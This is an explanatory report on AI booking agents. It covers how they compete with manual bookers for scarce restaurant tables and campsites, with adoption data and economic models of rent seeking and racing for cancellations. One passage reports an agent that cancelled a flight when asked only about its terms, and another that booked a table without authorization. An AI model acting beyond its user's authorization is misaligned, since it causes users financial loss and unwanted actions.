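# Who wins during partial adoption of AI booking agents

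## What is an AI booking agent, and how many people use one?

An AI booking agent is software that searches for, chooses and books a slot on one person's behalf, such as a restaurant table, a campsite, a concert ticket or a clinic appointment. It is built on a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Large technology companies released several such agents to the public in the second half of 2026. Most people are still manual bookers, who click, telephone or queue for themselves.

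Partial adoption is the period in which some of the people competing for the same slots have AI booking agents and others do not. How people book hardly matters when slots are plentiful. When there are too few, each slot that goes to an agent's user is lost to someone else, who may not have an agent. Who gains and loses depends on how providers allocate slots and how many of the people competing for them have agents.

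### How providers hand out scarce slots

The best-known scrambles for bookings come from timed release. The provider opens a batch of slots at an announced time, such as 10 a.m. on the first for all of next month's tables, and gives each slot to whoever books it first. A manual booker has to know the time, sign in beforehand, reload the page when booking opens, and click on a slot before it disappears. At a very popular restaurant or campground, the good slots can be gone within about a minute, so someone who is driving or teaching a class at that time has almost no chance of getting one.

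Slots also open one at a time, without notice, when somebody cancels. To catch one, a manual booker has to check the page repeatedly (known as polling), and most people tire of this after a few tries. Many platforms therefore offer a "notify" alert to tell users that a slot has opened. Because the alert often goes to many people at once, the slot tends to go to whoever is already holding their phone.

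With a waiting list, the provider keeps the names in order and offers each free slot to the next person. Speed matters much less here, because the manual booker needs only to join early and answer before the offer lapses. Many clinics and some restaurants still take bookings by telephone. The caller rings when the lines open, redials while they are engaged, and waits on hold. In England the morning rush of calls to family doctors is so common that it is known as the 8 a.m. scramble.

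### From a sentence to a confirmation

OpenAI has connected ChatGPT to the booking platforms OpenTable, Resy and Yelp. *ChatGPT can book restaurant reservations for you*, by the technology columnist Komando (2026), describes how the booking works. Suppose a user asks for a table for four at an Italian restaurant downtown on Saturday at seven, with good vegan options. ChatGPT may first ask her to approve the connection. It then works out the place, date, time and party size from her request and replies with available times. She can narrow these with further questions, such as whether there is a patio or anything before 6:30. When she picks a time, ChatGPT collects her contact details, passes on any special request and makes the booking.

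After that, she has to go to the platform to change or cancel the reservation. ChatGPT also doesn't take payment, so it can't book prepaid tasting menus or ticketed dinners. For busy places that don't take reservations, it can put her on Yelp's waiting list.

The user still does most of the choosing, unless she tells ChatGPT to book the best match. Muse, the agent from Facebook's parent company Meta, acts more independently. It can open a browser and fill out forms by itself, according to *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). Constantin (2026) adds in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* that each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer, and keeps working after the user closes the app. It can pay through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. A separate program called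 Sentinel, placed between Muse and the internet, allows low-risk steps and asks the user before anything consequential.

If the restaurant is full, that design would let the user ask the agent to book any Saturday table for four that comes free this month. The agent would keep checking the page until it found a cancellation, then fill in the form and book, perhaps while she slept. But if the permission check treats a booking as consequential and waits for her approval, the table may well go to someone else before she wakes up.

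OpenAI has a comparable product called Dots. OpenAI's announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, lists jobs that keep running in the background, such as watching several websites for an apartment that fits the user's budget. Watching for a cancelled campsite booking is much the same job. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can also sign in to websites with the help of a password manager, which matters because many booking sites require an account.

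Automated booking is older than language models. A booking bot is a script written for one site to book slots or watch for them, often for resale. Its programmer specifies every step, so it can be extremely fast on that site but useless once the layout changes. ABC News describes an AI agent as a traditional program joined to a language model, which lets it complete a task without step-by-step instructions. An AI booking agent can therefore try a site that nobody has prepared it for, and people who cannot program can use it. A notify alert only watches for openings and leaves the booking to the user.

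### The services on offer at the end of 2026

Restaurant booking inside ChatGPT began on 10 August 2026. PYMNTS reported the Yelp connection that day in *Yelp Lets Users Book Tables From Within ChatGPT* (2026); it covers reservations and waiting lists. According to Komando, the OpenTable connection works worldwide, Yelp's works in the United States and Canada, and Resy's works only in the United States. The feature was rolling out to every ChatGPT plan, including the free one, so it is probably the easiest way for an ordinary diner to try AI booking.

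Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026 for adults in the United States, with a free tier. By early December it had reached eight countries: the United States, Canada, Japan, Singapore, Mexico, Australia, the United Kingdom and Brazil, according to *机构：过去30天Muse全球日均下载量接近翻倍，全球覆盖超7亿用户* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 金融界. Muse launched in the European Union on 7 December, and the first use that Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) suggests to European readers is booking a ski weekend in the French Alps.

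OpenAI introduced Dots on 29 September (Bonifacic, 2026, *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*). At first, only Pro subscribers could use them. On 2 December, the company opened Dots to its cheaper Plus plan and to users in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). LifeVal, OpenAI's own test of how well agents handle everyday chores, includes finding and booking classes, which suggests that the company has bookings in mind.

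In August 2025, about a year before Muse and Dots appeared, Google added an agentic feature for finding restaurant tables to AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, starting with American subscribers to its top plan. The feature searches several booking platforms for open tables, then sends the user to the platform's page to finish. It is not a full booking agent because the user still has to complete the booking.

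The start-up Instinct is a smaller example. Gazetteer SF's *the internet is starting to look like ‘complete anarchy’* (2026) describes Instinct's assistant as invite-only, popular among venture capitalists and start-up people, and marketed as a way to get rid of chores, including dinner reservations.

### How many people use them

The best count of actual bookings comes from OpenTable. Its parent company, Booking Holdings, told investors on 3 November that OpenTable's ChatGPT connection had produced 190,000 seated covers (individual diners) in September. That was the connection's first complete month (EconoTimes, *OpenTable’s ChatGPT Integration Accounted for 190,000 Seated Covers in September*, 2026). The chief executive called it one of OpenTable's fastest-growing channels, "from a small base".

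The base is small. According to Salesforce's customer story, *OpenTable dishes out faster restaurant and diner help with Agentforce*, OpenTable helps 60,000 restaurants fill 1.9 billion seats a year. That is about 158 million seats in an average month, so ChatGPT accounted for roughly 0.12% of them, or one seat in 830. This estimate is rough, partly because the customer story is undated. It gives OpenTable's age as 27 years, and the company was founded in 1998, so the figures are probably from about 2025. Salesforce also does not specify whether the 1.9 billion includes diners who telephoned or walked in. If it does, ChatGPT's share of online bookings was higher. An agent that uses OpenTable's website through a browser, as Muse can, may also look like an ordinary customer and not be counted.

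Use of AI booking tools is growing quickly. In a press release of 26 August, which PYMNTS covered in *OpenTable Reports Diners Reached Through AI Tools Spend 20% More* (2026), OpenTable said that all its AI connections together had seated 17 times as many diners as a year earlier. If the ChatGPT channel grew 17-fold from its current level, it would reach about 2% of seats.

There are counts of Muse's users, but not of their bookings. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower of 10.2 million American downloads within 40 days of launch. Meta was promoting Muse heavily, devoting an estimated 39% of the company's own advertising spending to it in the first weeks of October. Downloads are a weak sign of use, and only 30% of the new American users remained after seven days. Internal Meta data seen by The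 Information and reported in *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* are more useful. Some weeks after the launch, over 3 million people were giving Muse at least one instruction a week, and over 4 million were using it in some way. Four million is about 1.5% of American adults.

Later numbers are mixed. Sensor Tower found that by 4 December the share of users who stayed for seven days had risen to 45%, about the same as Facebook's. 金融界 puts worldwide downloads over the previous 30 days at about 510,000 a day, but some 70% of those came from outside the United States. That leaves around 150,000 a day in the United States, down from roughly 255,000 a day in the first 40 days, so downloads there seem to have slowed. The same article mentions 700 million people, which is Morgan Stanley's estimate of how many internet users live where Muse is available, not how many use it.

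Most of these users are probably not booking tables or campsites. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that shopping, email and calendars were popular uses, according to Сизов (2026) in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* on the Ukrainian site InternetUA.

Shopping also shows how far people let agents act for them, and there are unusually good counts for the Black Friday weekend in the United States. Beforehand, 59% of consumers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping, according to a National Retail Federation survey that NPR cited in *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026). Wahba (2026) reported in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that only 23% of adults trusted AI to handle transactions for them. Agents placed about one order in 6,150 during the sales, according to Manic's *More Than Half Of Shoppers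 Used AI On Black Friday* (2026).

Spending data show a similar pattern. Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to a New York Times figure cited in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). Stripe processed $40 billion in payments over the same days in 2025, which would make the agents' share about 0.05%. Stripe's head of economic research pointed out that the technology was three months old.

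Shopping figures may understate demand for AI booking, since a diner who books through ChatGPT risks no money at the time. OpenTable's 0.12% is about seven times the share of orders that Manic reports, though both are far below 1%.

### Why the national figure can mislead

The figure that matters to a manual booker is the adoption share, written p, which is the fraction of the people competing for a given set of slots who use an agent. Agent users are almost certainly not spread evenly over all slots, so low overall use doesn't show that manual bookers have nothing to worry about yet. Most of OpenTable's 1.9 billion seats were presumably never scarce, and the share of early Tuesday suppers booked by agents has no bearing on who gets the one table at eight on Saturday.

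Take a city of 100,000 adults in which 1.5% have an agent, close to the Muse figure. That makes 1,500 people with agents and 98,500 without. Suppose that one in 1,000 of those without an agent tries for a table at a fashionable new restaurant, and one in 100 of those with an agent does. About 98 manual bookers then face 15 agents, and p is 13%, nearly nine times the citywide share. In general, if a is the share of the whole population with an agent, and an agent's user is r times as likely as anyone else to try for the slot, then

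p = ar / (ar + 1 − a).

With a at 1.5%, raising r from 10 to 30 takes p from 13% to 31%.

For some slots, r is likely to be well above 1. Asking an agent to try takes one sentence, while trying by hand takes a morning of reloading, so people with agents will try for more slots. People also get agents because they keep missing out on such slots. Early users also live and eat near one another, so the venture capitalists with an Instinct invitation probably want many of the same San Francisco tables. But at a clinic whose patients seldom use such software, r could just as well be below 1, which would make p lower than the national share.

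## How does an agent's speed change everyone's chance of a slot?

Suppose that N people each want one of S slots in a timed release, and that a share p of them have agents. Suppose also that every agent is faster than every manual booker, which exaggerates how good the agents are but keeps the arithmetic simple. Agent users take slots until they all have one or the slots run out, and manual bookers compete for whatever is left.

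There are pN people with agents. If that is no more than S, each of them is certain to get a slot. S − pN slots then remain for the N − pN manual bookers, so

manual booker's chance = (S − pN) / (N − pN).

If there are more agent users than slots, manual bookers have no chance at all, and the agent users compete with one another:

agent user's chance = S / (pN).

When nobody has an agent, everyone's chance is S/N, the scarcity ratio.

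### A campground with 100 sites

If a campground releases 100 sites for a holiday weekend and 1,000 people try to book one, each person has a 10% chance without agents.

| Adoption share (p) | Agent user's chance | Manual booker's chance | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 10% | – |
| 1% | 100% | 9.1% | 90.9 |
| 5% | 100% | 5.3% | 94.7 |
| 10% | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| 20% | 50% | 0% | 50 |
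| 50% | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| 100% | 10% | – | – |

Agents don't change the number of campsites, so 100 of the 1,000 people get one whatever p is, and the average chance stays at 10%. When p is 1%, ten people have agents, and each one's chance of a site rises by 90 percentage points, which adds up to nine sites. The 990 manual bookers lose those nine sites between them, or 0.9 points each. Someone who tries by hand every month would lose about one site every nine years.

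Hardly anyone would notice that. Even a manual booker whose chance had dropped to zero would struggle to tell, because 28% of people who try once a month with a 10% chance each time go a whole year without getting a site.

The gap between the two groups is widest when p equals S/N, here 10%. At that point, every agent user gets a site and no manual booker does. Until adoption reaches that level, new agent users gain at the expense of manual bookers, and beyond it they gain at the expense of other agent users. With 200 agent users competing for 100 sites, each has a 50% chance, five times what it was before anyone had an agent. An agent user's chance stays above the original 10% until everyone has an agent.

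The fewer slots there are, the fewer agent users it takes to book them all before manual bookers can. If the fashionable new restaurant releases only ten tables, its 15 agent users leave none for anyone else.

### When agents cost money

Suppose a campsite is worth $100 to everybody and an agent costs $20 for each release. The first person to buy an agent is certain to get a site and comes out $80 ahead, whereas a 10% chance by hand is worth only $10. Others then buy agents too. An agent is worth buying as long as it raises the buyer's chance of getting a site by more than 20 percentage points. Once p has passed 10%, manual bookers have no chance, so people keep buying agents until an agent user's chance falls to 20%, which happens at p = 50%.

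By then 500 people are paying $20 each, or $10,000 altogether. The 100 sites are also worth $10,000. Agent users therefore gain nothing on average, and the 500 people without agents get nothing either. Before there were any agents, the same 1,000 people had $10,000 worth of camping among them and paid no agent fees. In general, if a slot is worth V and an agent costs c, adoption stops at

p = SV / (Nc),

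or at 100% if the formula gives more than that.

If the agent costs $5, everyone buys it. Each person then has the same 10% chance as at the start, worth $10, but is $5 worse off because of the fee. Nobody gains by giving up her agent alone, because she would save $5 but lose a chance worth $10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person's best choice leaves all of them worse off. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) describes the same problem in academic hiring, where a professor who uses AI to increase a research assistant's output harms every other professor and assistant in the competition.

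Campers' total spending on agents rises with the price up to $10, because everyone still buys one. Between $10 and about $90, a higher price means fewer buyers, and the total stays at $10,000. A free agent would cost campers nothing and, once everyone had it, would leave each with the same chance of a slot as before. The free tiers of ChatGPT and Muse come close to this, though users still have to set the agent up and trust it with their accounts.

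Economists call this kind of competition rent seeking. Tollison (2012), in *The economic theory of rent seeking*, credits the concept to a 1967 article by Gordon Tullock. The central idea is that a mere transfer from one person to another can still cause society a large loss if people spend real resources trying to capture it. Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, gave the example of ten firms with an equal chance of winning a monopoly worth $1 million. Each is willing to spend $100,000, so together they spend the whole million. The 500 campers who each pay $20 for a one-in-five chance of a $100 site also spend, in total, as much as the sites are worth.

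Posner also explained that these costs are hard to see because most of the money is spent on attempts that fail. At the campground, 100 agent users get a site and each finish $80 ahead, and they probably recommend the agent to their friends. The other 400 lose $20 each, so the total gains and total losses are both $8,000.

Campers lose the fees they pay for agents, even though the fees are income for the companies that sell them. Some of that income is also used up, because the companies spend money on computing and advertising to win subscribers. Posner argued similarly that bribes lead to waste, because the prospect of collecting them draws people into competing for the jobs that attract them.

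Cheaper agents would leave campers with more of the value if each person bought only one, but people may buy more. *Search Contests* (2026) analyzes a contest in which competitors pay for every search and can search as often as they like. Their expected total spending equals the value of the prize, however cheap a search is, because people search more when it costs less. Each competitor's expected gain is zero.

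In the Oklahoma land rushes, thousands of people raced to claim plots of land. Allen and Leonard (2019), in *Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes*, studied over 73,000 homestead claims and found that people raced faster where the land was better or racing was cheaper. A fall in the price of booking agents could also lead users to race faster, depending on how much extra speed the more expensive agents offer.

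### Booking by hand has a cost too

The campground example leaves out the time people spend booking manually. *A Theory of Rationing by Waiting* (Barzel, 1974) is the classic treatment of how people obtain goods by spending time. Clemson University's lecture notes on Barzel's theory (2005) present standing in line as a way to work for a good. Charles Holt and Roger Sherman took the idea further in 1982 and named such queues "waiting-line auctions". *Cued to Queue* (Hirsch and Tang, 2025) explains that people in these queues bid with their time. Those who arrive earliest get the good, so each person weighs the better chance from arriving earlier against the longer wait. In an ordinary auction the seller receives the winning bid, but nobody receives the hours that people spend in a queue.

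*No Screening is More Efficient with Multiple Objects* (Noda and Okada, 2024) applies this reasoning to vaccine appointments during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many authorities opened appointments to everyone eligible at the same moment, so people watched for announcements, logged in early, refreshed the page and redialed. In Lee County, Florida, people camped overnight. In Massachusetts, the website failed when the state widened eligibility and hundreds of thousands of people tried to book. This effort did not produce any more doses. The paper shows that in the extreme case, where everyone places the same value on a given slot, the effort people spend competing uses up the slots' entire value.

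Counting the effort of booking by hand changes the conclusion about the $5 agent. Suppose each manual attempt to book a campsite takes $8 worth of time and effort, whether or not it succeeds. A 10% chance of a site is worth $10, so a manual booker is $2 ahead on average. If everyone has a $5 agent that takes no effort to use, each person is $5 ahead. That makes everyone $3 better off, even though nobody's chance of getting a site has improved. With a $20 agent, everyone still ends up with no net gain, but that is only $2 each less than they had when booking by hand.

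*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) leaves open whether congestion from agents' searches could erase the gains from cheaper searching. In this example, the answer depends on whether the agent's fee is larger than the value of the time it saves. If the fee is $5 and the agent saves $8 worth of effort, people are better off once they all have agents.

Partial adoption is harder on manual bookers than these final outcomes suggest, because they keep putting in time while their chances shrink. When p is 5%, a manual booker puts in $8 worth of effort for a chance worth about $5.30. Trying by hand stops being worthwhile when just over 2% of competitors have agents, but few manual bookers would realize it, as the year of failures showed. Some would eventually give up, which would improve the odds for the rest.

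Agents also change who has an advantage. *Lottery Rather than Waiting-Line Auction* (Koh, Yang and Zhu, 2006) points out that the first people in a queue may be those with the most time to spare rather than those who want the good most. A retired camper who can always be online at 10 a.m. has an edge over a surgeon who is operating at that hour, but the surgeon has the edge if she gets an agent.

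### A race for a cancelled table

When a slot opens through a cancellation, an agent's advantage comes from checking often.

Suppose that 40 people want a table at a full restaurant, and each checks the page once an hour, at different times. When a table opens up, each has a 1 in 40 chance of seeing it first, or 2.5%. Now a 41st person joins with an agent that checks 200 times an hour, which is once every 18 seconds. On average, the agent finds the table 9 seconds after it appears. There is only about a 10% chance that one of the 40 people happens to look within 9 seconds. The exact calculation averages over all the possible delays between 0 and 18 seconds:

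agent's chance = (200/41) × [1 − (1 − 1/200)^41] ≈ 91%.

The 40 manual bookers share the other 9%, so each person's chance falls from 2.5% to 0.23%. The result depends somewhat on how regularly people check. If everyone, including the agent, checked at random moments, the agent would make 200 of the 240 checks in an average hour and win 83% of the time. If the table opens at 3 a.m., when all 40 people are asleep, the agent wins every time.

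Because there is only one slot, the gap between agent users and manual bookers is widest when just one person uses an agent. If a 42nd person joins with the same agent, the two agent users together get the slot 94% of the time, or 47% each. The first agent user's chance falls by 44 percentage points, while the 40 manual bookers' combined chance falls by only 3.

A short delay, such as waiting for its user's approval, can erase Muse's advantage. If approval takes a minute and the restaurant does not hold the table meanwhile, the agent's chance falls from 91% to 46%. If it takes ten minutes, the agent wins fewer than one table in 1,000. An agent that may book without asking is therefore far more useful in this kind of race than one that has to ask first.

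### When the assumptions do not hold

Speed is worth little when there are nearly enough slots for everyone. If the campground had 900 sites for the 1,000 people, a manual booker's chance would fall only from 90% to 89% when 10% of people had agents. Being the first to get an agent would raise a person's chance by 10 percentage points, which is worth $10, so nobody would pay $20 for one.

But the gap widens as more people get agents. At p = 50%, a manual booker's chance is 80% and an agent user's is still 100%, so an agent is now worth its $20. If a free trial pushed adoption past 50%, everyone else would have a reason to buy one too. They would all then be paying $20 for the same 90% chance they had before anyone used an agent.

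Sellers who can adjust their prices might raise them to recover the fees that customers with agents avoid, leaving customers without agents to pay more. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) tested this in a simulated car-rental market, with language models playing the renters, their assistants and the sellers. Half the renters received assistants. After sellers adjusted their prices, assisted renters saved $8.70 per renter-day. Unassisted renters spent only $0.40 more, and the margin of error included zero.

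More than 40% of the savings came from assistants completing rentals that their users would otherwise have failed to finish, and so would have paid for taxis instead. Cars were not scarce in this market, so one person's booking did not take a car from someone else. This was only a simulation, and its renters read the fine print on 82.5% of days, while in studies of real shoppers 1% or fewer open it.

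Real agents also fail sometimes. Suppose an agent completes a booking with probability q, and its user does not try by hand as well. As long as agents do not take every slot, an agent user's chance is q and a manual booker's is (S − qpN) / (N − pN). The agent user has the better chance when q is greater than S/N. At the campground with 100 sites, an agent that succeeded only 20% of the time would still double its user's original 10% chance. At the campground with 900 sites, an agent would have to succeed more than 90% of the time to be worth using. Unreliable agents are therefore most useful for the slots that are hardest to get. They also leave more slots for manual bookers. If agents succeeded 60% of the time at the 100-site campground, manual bookers would keep some chance until p reached 17%.

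A fast agent can still choose badly. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), AI agents and people chose between two roads that slowed as traffic increased. After a warning that others might follow the same routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44.

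*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports similar crowding when agents had to choose between two options with limited capacity. Agents running the model Haiku picked the same option in every decision, even after learning how many others were competing. Agents running Sol spread themselves out without a rule telling them to. Neither experiment was a race, so the results don't cast doubt on agents' speed. But they suggest that if thousands of users leave the choice to a few similar models, the agents may all try to book the 8:00 table while people get the one at 6:30.

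The campground example also assumed that everyone wanted a site equally. In reality some people want one much more than others. A race might give the slots to those people, but the time they spend waiting can cancel out most of the benefit. Suppose the values that the 1,000 people place on a site are spread evenly from nothing to $200. If the campground assigns its 100 sites at random, the campers receive $10,000 worth of camping, an average of $100 each. In a waiting-line auction, the sites go to people who value them at about $190 on average, but those people wait so long that only about $1,000 of the total benefit is left, according to the formula that Koh and colleagues derive for values spread in this way.

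A $20 agent falls between the two. The half of people who value a site at more than $100 buy it. The sites go to people who value them at $150 on average, or $15,000 in total, but buyers pay $10,000 in fees. That leaves $5,000, half of what random assignment would have given them for free. Even the keenest camper, who values a site at $200, is no better off than under random assignment, because a 20% chance minus the $20 fee is worth the same to her as a free 10% chance. Koh and colleagues find that queues can do better than lotteries when most people care little about the good and a few care a great deal. Agents might also do well in such cases, if the buyers are the people who care most and not just those with the most money.

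The strongest case for agents is that they can fill slots that would otherwise go unused. Suppose ten of the 100 campers cancel so late that no manual booker notices. Only 90 sites get used, and each person's real chance is 9%. If ten people have agents that take only the late cancellations, all 100 sites get used, and each agent user gets one. The other 990 people still compete for 90 sites, and their chance rises slightly, to 9.1%, because they have ten fewer rivals.

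How often this happens depends on how many late cancellations a provider has and whether its waiting list already fills them. Agents could also make the problem worse, because a user can ask in one sentence for tables at four restaurants on the same evening, intending to cancel three. Deacon and Sonstelie (1989), in *The Welfare Costs of Rationing by Waiting*, found a comparable habit under gasoline price controls, when drivers responded to queues by buying more fuel on each visit. They estimated that this habit and the time spent waiting together cost drivers 116% of what the controls had saved them.

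## What have AI booking agents achieved against manual bookers so far?

The calculations so far are based on the assumptions that agents are fast and usually complete the booking. Hardly anyone has tested either assumption on slots that other people were trying to book by hand. The public evidence consists of one newspaper experiment, a few users' accounts, complaints from restaurants and some tests on travel websites.

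### A newspaper's bot

The clearest public case of AI winning a scarce booking is a test that the Canadian newspaper The Globe and Mail had run by August 2026. The newspaper used an AI bot to wait in line online for a booking in high demand. Getting the booking as soon as it became available was "remarkably easy", according to Isaacs (2026) in *The AI in the line*, an interview published by McMaster University.

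This is only one case, though. Isaacs mentions concert tickets, campsites and children's swimming lessons as things Canadians scramble for, but doesn't say what the newspaper booked, how many times it tried, or how people booking by hand did at the same moment. A bot that works only one time in five could still succeed on its first try, so we can't infer much about the success rate from one success.

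The interviewee, Keiwan Wind, an assistant professor of information systems at McMaster, thought the experiment mattered instead because making such a bot used to take considerable programming skill, and now a person can increasingly do it by describing the task to an AI. He also cautioned that there is no good evidence of how widely people use AI agents to reserve campsites, swimming lessons or summer camps.

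Wind's point about programming applies to speed as well as access. An agent that looks at each page, asks a language model what to do and then clicks typically needs several seconds per step. If the language model instead writes a script beforehand, the script can run as fast as a traditional booking bot, so a person who cannot program could have a bot's speed with an agent's convenience.

### The investor who wanted a table at 4 Charles

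The best-known story about an AI booking agent concerns 4 Charles Prime Rib, a small and very popular restaurant in Manhattan. An investor set an agent to watch for a table there on the booking platform Resy. According to 曾 (2026), in *AI開始替消費者搶餐廳訂位 餐飲業者得先整理自己的訂位流程*, the investor was JC Bahr-de Stefano of the venture capital firm Better Tomorrow Ventures, and the agent at one stage made about 200 requests an hour. That article promotes a Taiwanese booking service for restaurants, so its figure needs support from another source. Jackson (2026), in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?*, offers some support, quoting a rate of "hundreds of times every hour of the day."

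Jackson, citing CNN, writes that Resy then banned the man in August, but 曾 and Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) report that it suspended his account temporarily. The Direct Message News article links to a Business Insider story about what is apparently the same case and identifies the agent as Instinct. A temporary suspension is more likely because that claim is more specific and people often call any loss of access a ban.

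None of the three reports says whether he got the table. He probably hadn't by the time Resy stepped in, because an agent looking for one table has no reason to continue after booking it.

The agent that won 91% of the time in the cancelled-table example also checked 200 times an hour, but its rivals checked only once an hour. At 4 Charles, the rivals probably include people using Resy's notify alert, and some may respond within seconds. If the fastest of them books five seconds after a table appears, an agent that checks every 18 seconds has only a 28% chance of seeing the table before it's taken. Checking more often would improve its odds but also make it easier for Resy to notice.

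An agent's user who loses the account is worse off than a manual booker, because they can no longer book on that platform by hand either. Something similar happened on eBay to a software engineer who was trying out Instinct. Gazetteer SF reports that more than 20 new listings appeared on his profile so quickly that eBay suspected a hacker. The site removed the listings, reset his password and locked the account.

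### Restaurants that sell out in seconds

On 9 November 2026, a reporter tried to book a table at the San Francisco restaurant Julius' Castle when reservations opened on OpenTable at noon. Every table he chose came up as no longer available, and within about 90 seconds a whole month of reservations was gone. He found it hard to believe that people had made all the bookings by hand. His article, *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts* (Barmann, 2026), also describes a one-night pizza event at the restaurant A16 a week earlier. One customer had a table for two in the checkout, and "within two seconds, everything was gone."

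People can empty a booking page that fast without any help. Suppose Julius' Castle released 900 tables, 30 for each of 30 nights, and 3,000 people were waiting at noon. Someone who gets an error message can try another time slot within about ten seconds, so in 90 seconds they could make 27,000 attempts between them, or 30 for every table. Most attempts would fail, and most people would see the same message that Barmann did. A one-night event has far fewer tables and could sell out sooner.

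Even if software took some of the tables, it may not have been an AI agent. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that resale bots were already booking seats at the popular New York bar Double Chicken Please. A sell-out within two seconds fits a script better than an agent that pauses to interpret each page.

OpenTable could learn much more from its own records. A person needs at least a few seconds to choose a time and confirm it. If OpenTable found that hundreds of customers' bookings were complete within two seconds of noon, it could be fairly sure software had made them. It would still have to work out which were for resale and which were for someone's own dinner.

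### Where agents get stuck

Tests on travel sites suggest that many agents are too slow for this kind of race. In 2026, the consultancy Bain & Company tried to book trips with several large European and North American airlines and two big online travel agencies. It used plug-ins from the travel agencies, agents that operate a browser, and chatbot-generated links to airline pages. None of these tools reliably reached the payment page, which Bain counted as success.

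The browser agents often stalled on basic page elements such as the date picker or fare menu. They made no progress for 10 to 20 minutes, then stopped and sent the user to another site. Others failed at CAPTCHAs or two-factor authentication, or because the session timed out. Users often had to step in. The agents did better on travel agencies' sites than on airlines' own.

Booking a flight is harder than booking a table because it has more steps. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, it finishes a four-step restaurant booking 81% of the time but a twelve-step flight booking only 54% of the time. Bain & Company's results therefore probably understate how well agents book restaurants. Agents have also improved quickly, so the tests may understate what the best ones can do now.

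An unreliable agent is worth using for scarce slots only if it is fast when it works, so the delays matter more than the failures. At Julius' Castle, an agent that spent ten minutes on the calendar would have found no tables left. Stawski (2026), in *Use AI to book restaurants that sell out in minutes*, also considered agents unreliable "in a race decided in seconds." This was a travel writer's opinion from early August, before Muse and Dots came out. He advised readers to have a chatbot work out when each restaurant's bookings open and set reminders, then book by hand.

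Some companies now block AI agents, so a new test on airline sites would partly measure the airlines' policies. Delta has stopped agents from booking tickets, and users have reported new blocks at the rail company Amtrak, according to a Verge report summarized in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents* (Neely, 2026). Some agents also trigger the sites' defenses against fraud and data scraping. In November, United also blocked AI assistants from booking (Jairaj, 2026, *United blocks AI assistants from booking flights*).

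ChatGPT's connection to OpenTable avoids most of these obstacles because ChatGPT doesn't have to navigate a website. The 190,000 diners seated through it in September show that it can complete ordinary bookings in large numbers. OpenTable has not published how many of those tables were scarce, or how many users asked for a table and failed to get one.

Agents have also started phoning restaurants. Dave Strauss, co-owner of the London restaurant Bouchon Racine, takes bookings by phone every day from 11 a.m. He recently answered a call from someone who sounded human but slightly off, and when he asked, the caller confirmed that it was an AI. Faisal (2026), in *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants*, reports that Strauss argued with it and told it never to call again. An agent can redial all morning, but the person who answers can still refuse the booking.

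### Bookings that go wrong

An agent can book a table that doesn't suit its user. Amanda Signorelli, co-owner of the Golden Steer in New York, told the food site Grub Street that AI bookings were the most likely to be cancelled and the "most prone to errors," as quoted by Barmann. In one case, an agent booked a table for five for a party of two. British restaurants also report trouble with automated requests, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026).

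Signorelli sees a lot of bookings, but she gave no cancellation rates. AI bookings could also look more error-prone than they are, because restaurants may be more likely to notice an agent when it makes a mistake. A correct booking made by an agent through an ordinary web page looks like any other reservation, but if a couple arrives to find a table for five, the staff ask what happened and learn about the agent.

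Users have also described some serious mistakes, including two by Instinct that Direct Message News collected from posts on X. One user asked about the cancellation terms for a flight, and the agent cancelled the flight. A man in Los Angeles had to pay a $200 cancellation fee after the agent booked a restaurant table without his authorization. Nobody knows what share of bookings went wrong, but the second story suggests that Instinct can complete a restaurant booking.

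Whether manual bookers benefit when agent users cancel depends on how the restaurant offers the freed tables. Suppose agent users book 40 of a restaurant's 50 tables and later cancel 12. If the 12 tables come back one at a time and agents take 91% of them, manual bookers get about one. If the restaurant calls the people on its waiting list instead, manual bookers can get many more.

### How to measure the advantage

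Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how often agent users and manual bookers succeed when they try for the same slots. Booking platforms could attempt one with their existing data, but the results would be hard to interpret. For example, agent users might mostly try for tables that a manual booker has a 5% chance of getting, and their agents might raise that chance to 20%. If manual bookers mostly try for easier tables and succeed 60% of the time, a simple comparison would show agent users succeeding a third as often, even though the agents quadrupled their chances. Platforms may also have no record of people who gave up before choosing a table, and they can't always recognize an agent that books through a browser.

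An experiment would avoid these problems. Researchers could recruit people who want a campsite on the same holiday weekends and randomly assign them to use an agent or book by hand. About 200 attempts in each group would usually be enough to distinguish a 10% success rate from a 20% one. The experiment should focus on places that regularly sell out, because an average over all restaurants or campgrounds would hide most of the effect. For example, Resy's chief executive told Fox Business that resale bots affected fewer than 2% of the restaurants on its platform (*Restaurateur says 'fighting for our lives' against reservation scalping trend*).

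A third group should book by hand with reminders prepared by a chatbot, as Stawski recommends. Many manual bookers lose because they forget the opening time or get the time zone wrong. If reminders alone closed most of the gap between manual bookers and agents, people could get much of the benefit without giving an agent access to their accounts.

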